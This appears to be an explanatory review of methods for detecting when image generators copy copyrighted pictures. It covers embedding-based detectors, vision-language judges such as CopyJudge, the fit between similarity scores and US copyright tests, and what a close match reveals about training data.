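
The figures are probably too high as an estimate of near-copies. The paper's examples of false matches include pairs that share only grass, helmets or buildings, and pairs with the same theme or style. On the D-Rep test in *CopyJudge*, about a third of PDF-Embedding's flags were wrong, and searching 12 million images creates many more chances for false matches.

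*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compared PDF-Embedding's levels with a separate measure of how much visual material an output reuses. Among pairs at level 5, that measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. The paper also made artificial copies by replacing all, half, a quarter or none of an image's patches with patches from a source. It concludes that SSCD and PDF-Embedding detect broad resemblance but measure partial copying less reliably.

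Wang and colleagues' test on other generators is also inconclusive. On 100 confirmed copies from each generator, the average predicted similarity was about 0.8 for PDF-Embedding and between 0.12 and 0.30 for SSCD. The test included no non-copies, so a program that called every pair a perfect copy would have scored highest.

### Vision-language judges and false alarms

A vision-language model can also flag almost everything. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 generated pictures, some clearly showing one of five characters and others only resembling one. The table compares the share of pictures that people labelled as infringing with the share of each model's flags that were correct. Claude 3.5 was given no labelled examples, while GPT-4o mini was given some.

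| Character | Infringing pictures | Correct flags, Claude 3.5 | Correct flags, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 41% | 42% | 58% |
| Batman | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| Iron Man | 44% | 43% | 52% |
| Superman | 53% | 55% | 67% |
| Super Mario | 64% | 64% | 82% |

Claude 3.5 caught every infringing picture, but its flags were right no more often than flags on randomly chosen pictures would be. It must have flagged nearly all of them. GPT-4o mini did somewhat better with examples. It still flagged pictures for single features such as golden armour, a moustache or a cape. (Both models are old by now, and current ones may be more careful.)

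*CopyJudge* avoided this on its character pictures, where it flagged none of the 30 non-infringing ones. However, it had the advantage of a specific source image, 18 example pairs with human ratings, and a threshold chosen by F1.

The rated examples seem to have mattered most. In a smaller test on 200 D-Rep pairs, GPT-4o alone had an F1 of 42.4%. Adding the steps modelled on legal analysis raised it to 44.8%, and adding the rated examples instead raised it to 48.4%. With all the components, including a debate between several copies of the model, F1 reached 51.7%. Results varied by about 2 points between runs.

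Its explanations don't always match its scores. It rated two pictures of colourful streets 4.0 out of 5 for similarity, where people had given them 1, but its explanation was that the streets probably show a common cultural scene, which makes infringement less likely.

### The legal test behind these methods

In US law, a copyright owner has to show that the other party had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. *RLCP* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests that courts typically use to judge similarity, both of which the owner must meet. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, and the intrinsic test is whether an ordinary audience would get the same overall impression from both works.

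RLCP imitates this with two numbers. For the semantic half, it uses the mean squared difference between the two images' CLIP vectors, $d_{\text{sem}}$. For the perceptual half, it uses the LPIPS distance, $d_{\text{perc}}$. It turns both into similarities and adds them with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$S=\alpha\left(1-\frac{d_{\text{sem}}}{1+d_{\text{sem}}}\right)+\beta\,\frac{1-d_{\text{perc}}}{1+d_{\text{perc}}}$$

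The text describes the same conversion for both halves, but the formulas differ. A distance of 0.6 becomes 0.625 under the first formula and 0.25 under the second. Anyone reimplementing RLCP would have to decide which one was intended.

CLIP and LPIPS only loosely match the legal test. CLIP summarises subject matter in one vector without listing expressive elements, and the workers whose judgements shaped LPIPS compared damaged patches 64 pixels wide rather than whole works. Shi and colleagues checked their score on 10 paintings and found it was highest when they compared a painting with itself, but any reasonable distance would pass that check.

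They then trained an image generator to lower the score. For cartoon characters, the score fell from 70.2% to 20.8%, while a standard measure of image quality got worse. Because the generator was trained to lower this score, the fall is weak evidence that people would see fewer infringing pictures.

*CopyJudge* follows a different legal procedure, which courts developed for software and which has three steps:

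1. Abstraction: a vision-language model describes each image's composition, themes, colours and textures in words.
2. Filtration: a second model removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as generic ideas, common patterns and public-domain material.
3. Comparison: three models score the similarity of what remains, read each other's scores and reasons, and revise. They stop when their scores are close or after five rounds, and another model gives the final score.

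The filtration step addresses a real weakness of LPIPS, which counts a plain white background or a standard pose the same way as an original drawing. But the *CopyJudge* test doesn't show that the step applies copyright law correctly. Its artworks include the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*, which are in the public domain, so a judge that followed the instructions strictly would filter out everything in them and find no infringement. Because the test still labels close imitations of them as infringing, its labels record strong resemblance rather than legal infringement.

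### Why no distance can settle infringement

The distance between two images doesn't answer most of what a court has to decide, including whether anyone had access to the original, who owns it, whether its owner licensed the use, and whether an exception such as fair use applies. It is also computed without separating protected from unprotected parts. Two photographers who stand at the same viewpoint can take nearly identical pictures of a landmark without copying each other.

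LPIPS can also miss possible infringement. A new drawing of Mickey Mouse in a pose that Disney never published may infringe, but it would probably have a large LPIPS distance from every existing picture of Mickey. LPIPS could at most help a person find pairs worth a closer look. The *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect* paper acknowledges a similar limit in its own labels, which rest on common sense and agreement between annotators, while legal thresholds vary between countries.

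### Does a close match show that the source was in the training data?

A close match is evidence that a model trained on the source, but it can have other causes, such as training on another copy. Webster and colleagues found hundreds of millions of duplicates in LAION-2B, so a match with a photograph on one website may come from a cropped or resized version on another. In that case the model did copy the picture, but the file on the first website wasn't necessarily in its training set.

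The two images may also look alike because they share a template, as with *MONET*'s false matches and the product photographs on which Majhi and Bagchi's audit of Stable Diffusion 2 failed. Simple images, such as a blue sky, can match by chance.

Resemblance can also come from the prompt. *CopyJudge* includes an automatic attack in which a vision-language model writes a prompt describing a source image and keeps adding detail until the output scores as highly similar. The paper tests this attack on DALL-E 3, a commercial generator, without naming the characters or artworks. Some of the likeness in those outputs came from the prompts. The generator may still have needed training pictures of Mickey Mouse to draw him well, but the match doesn't identify which ones. An image published after the model finished training can't be the source of the output.

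Searching the actual training data removes part of the doubt about a match, because the matching image was certainly available to the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* generated images from 100,000 real users' prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared them with about 400 million of its training images, roughly 40% of the total. Some prompts described the matching picture exactly, as with "Jake Gyllenhaal", and could account for some of the likeness. Matches whose prompts didn't mention what the picture showed are stronger evidence of copying, because the details must have come from somewhere other than the prompt.
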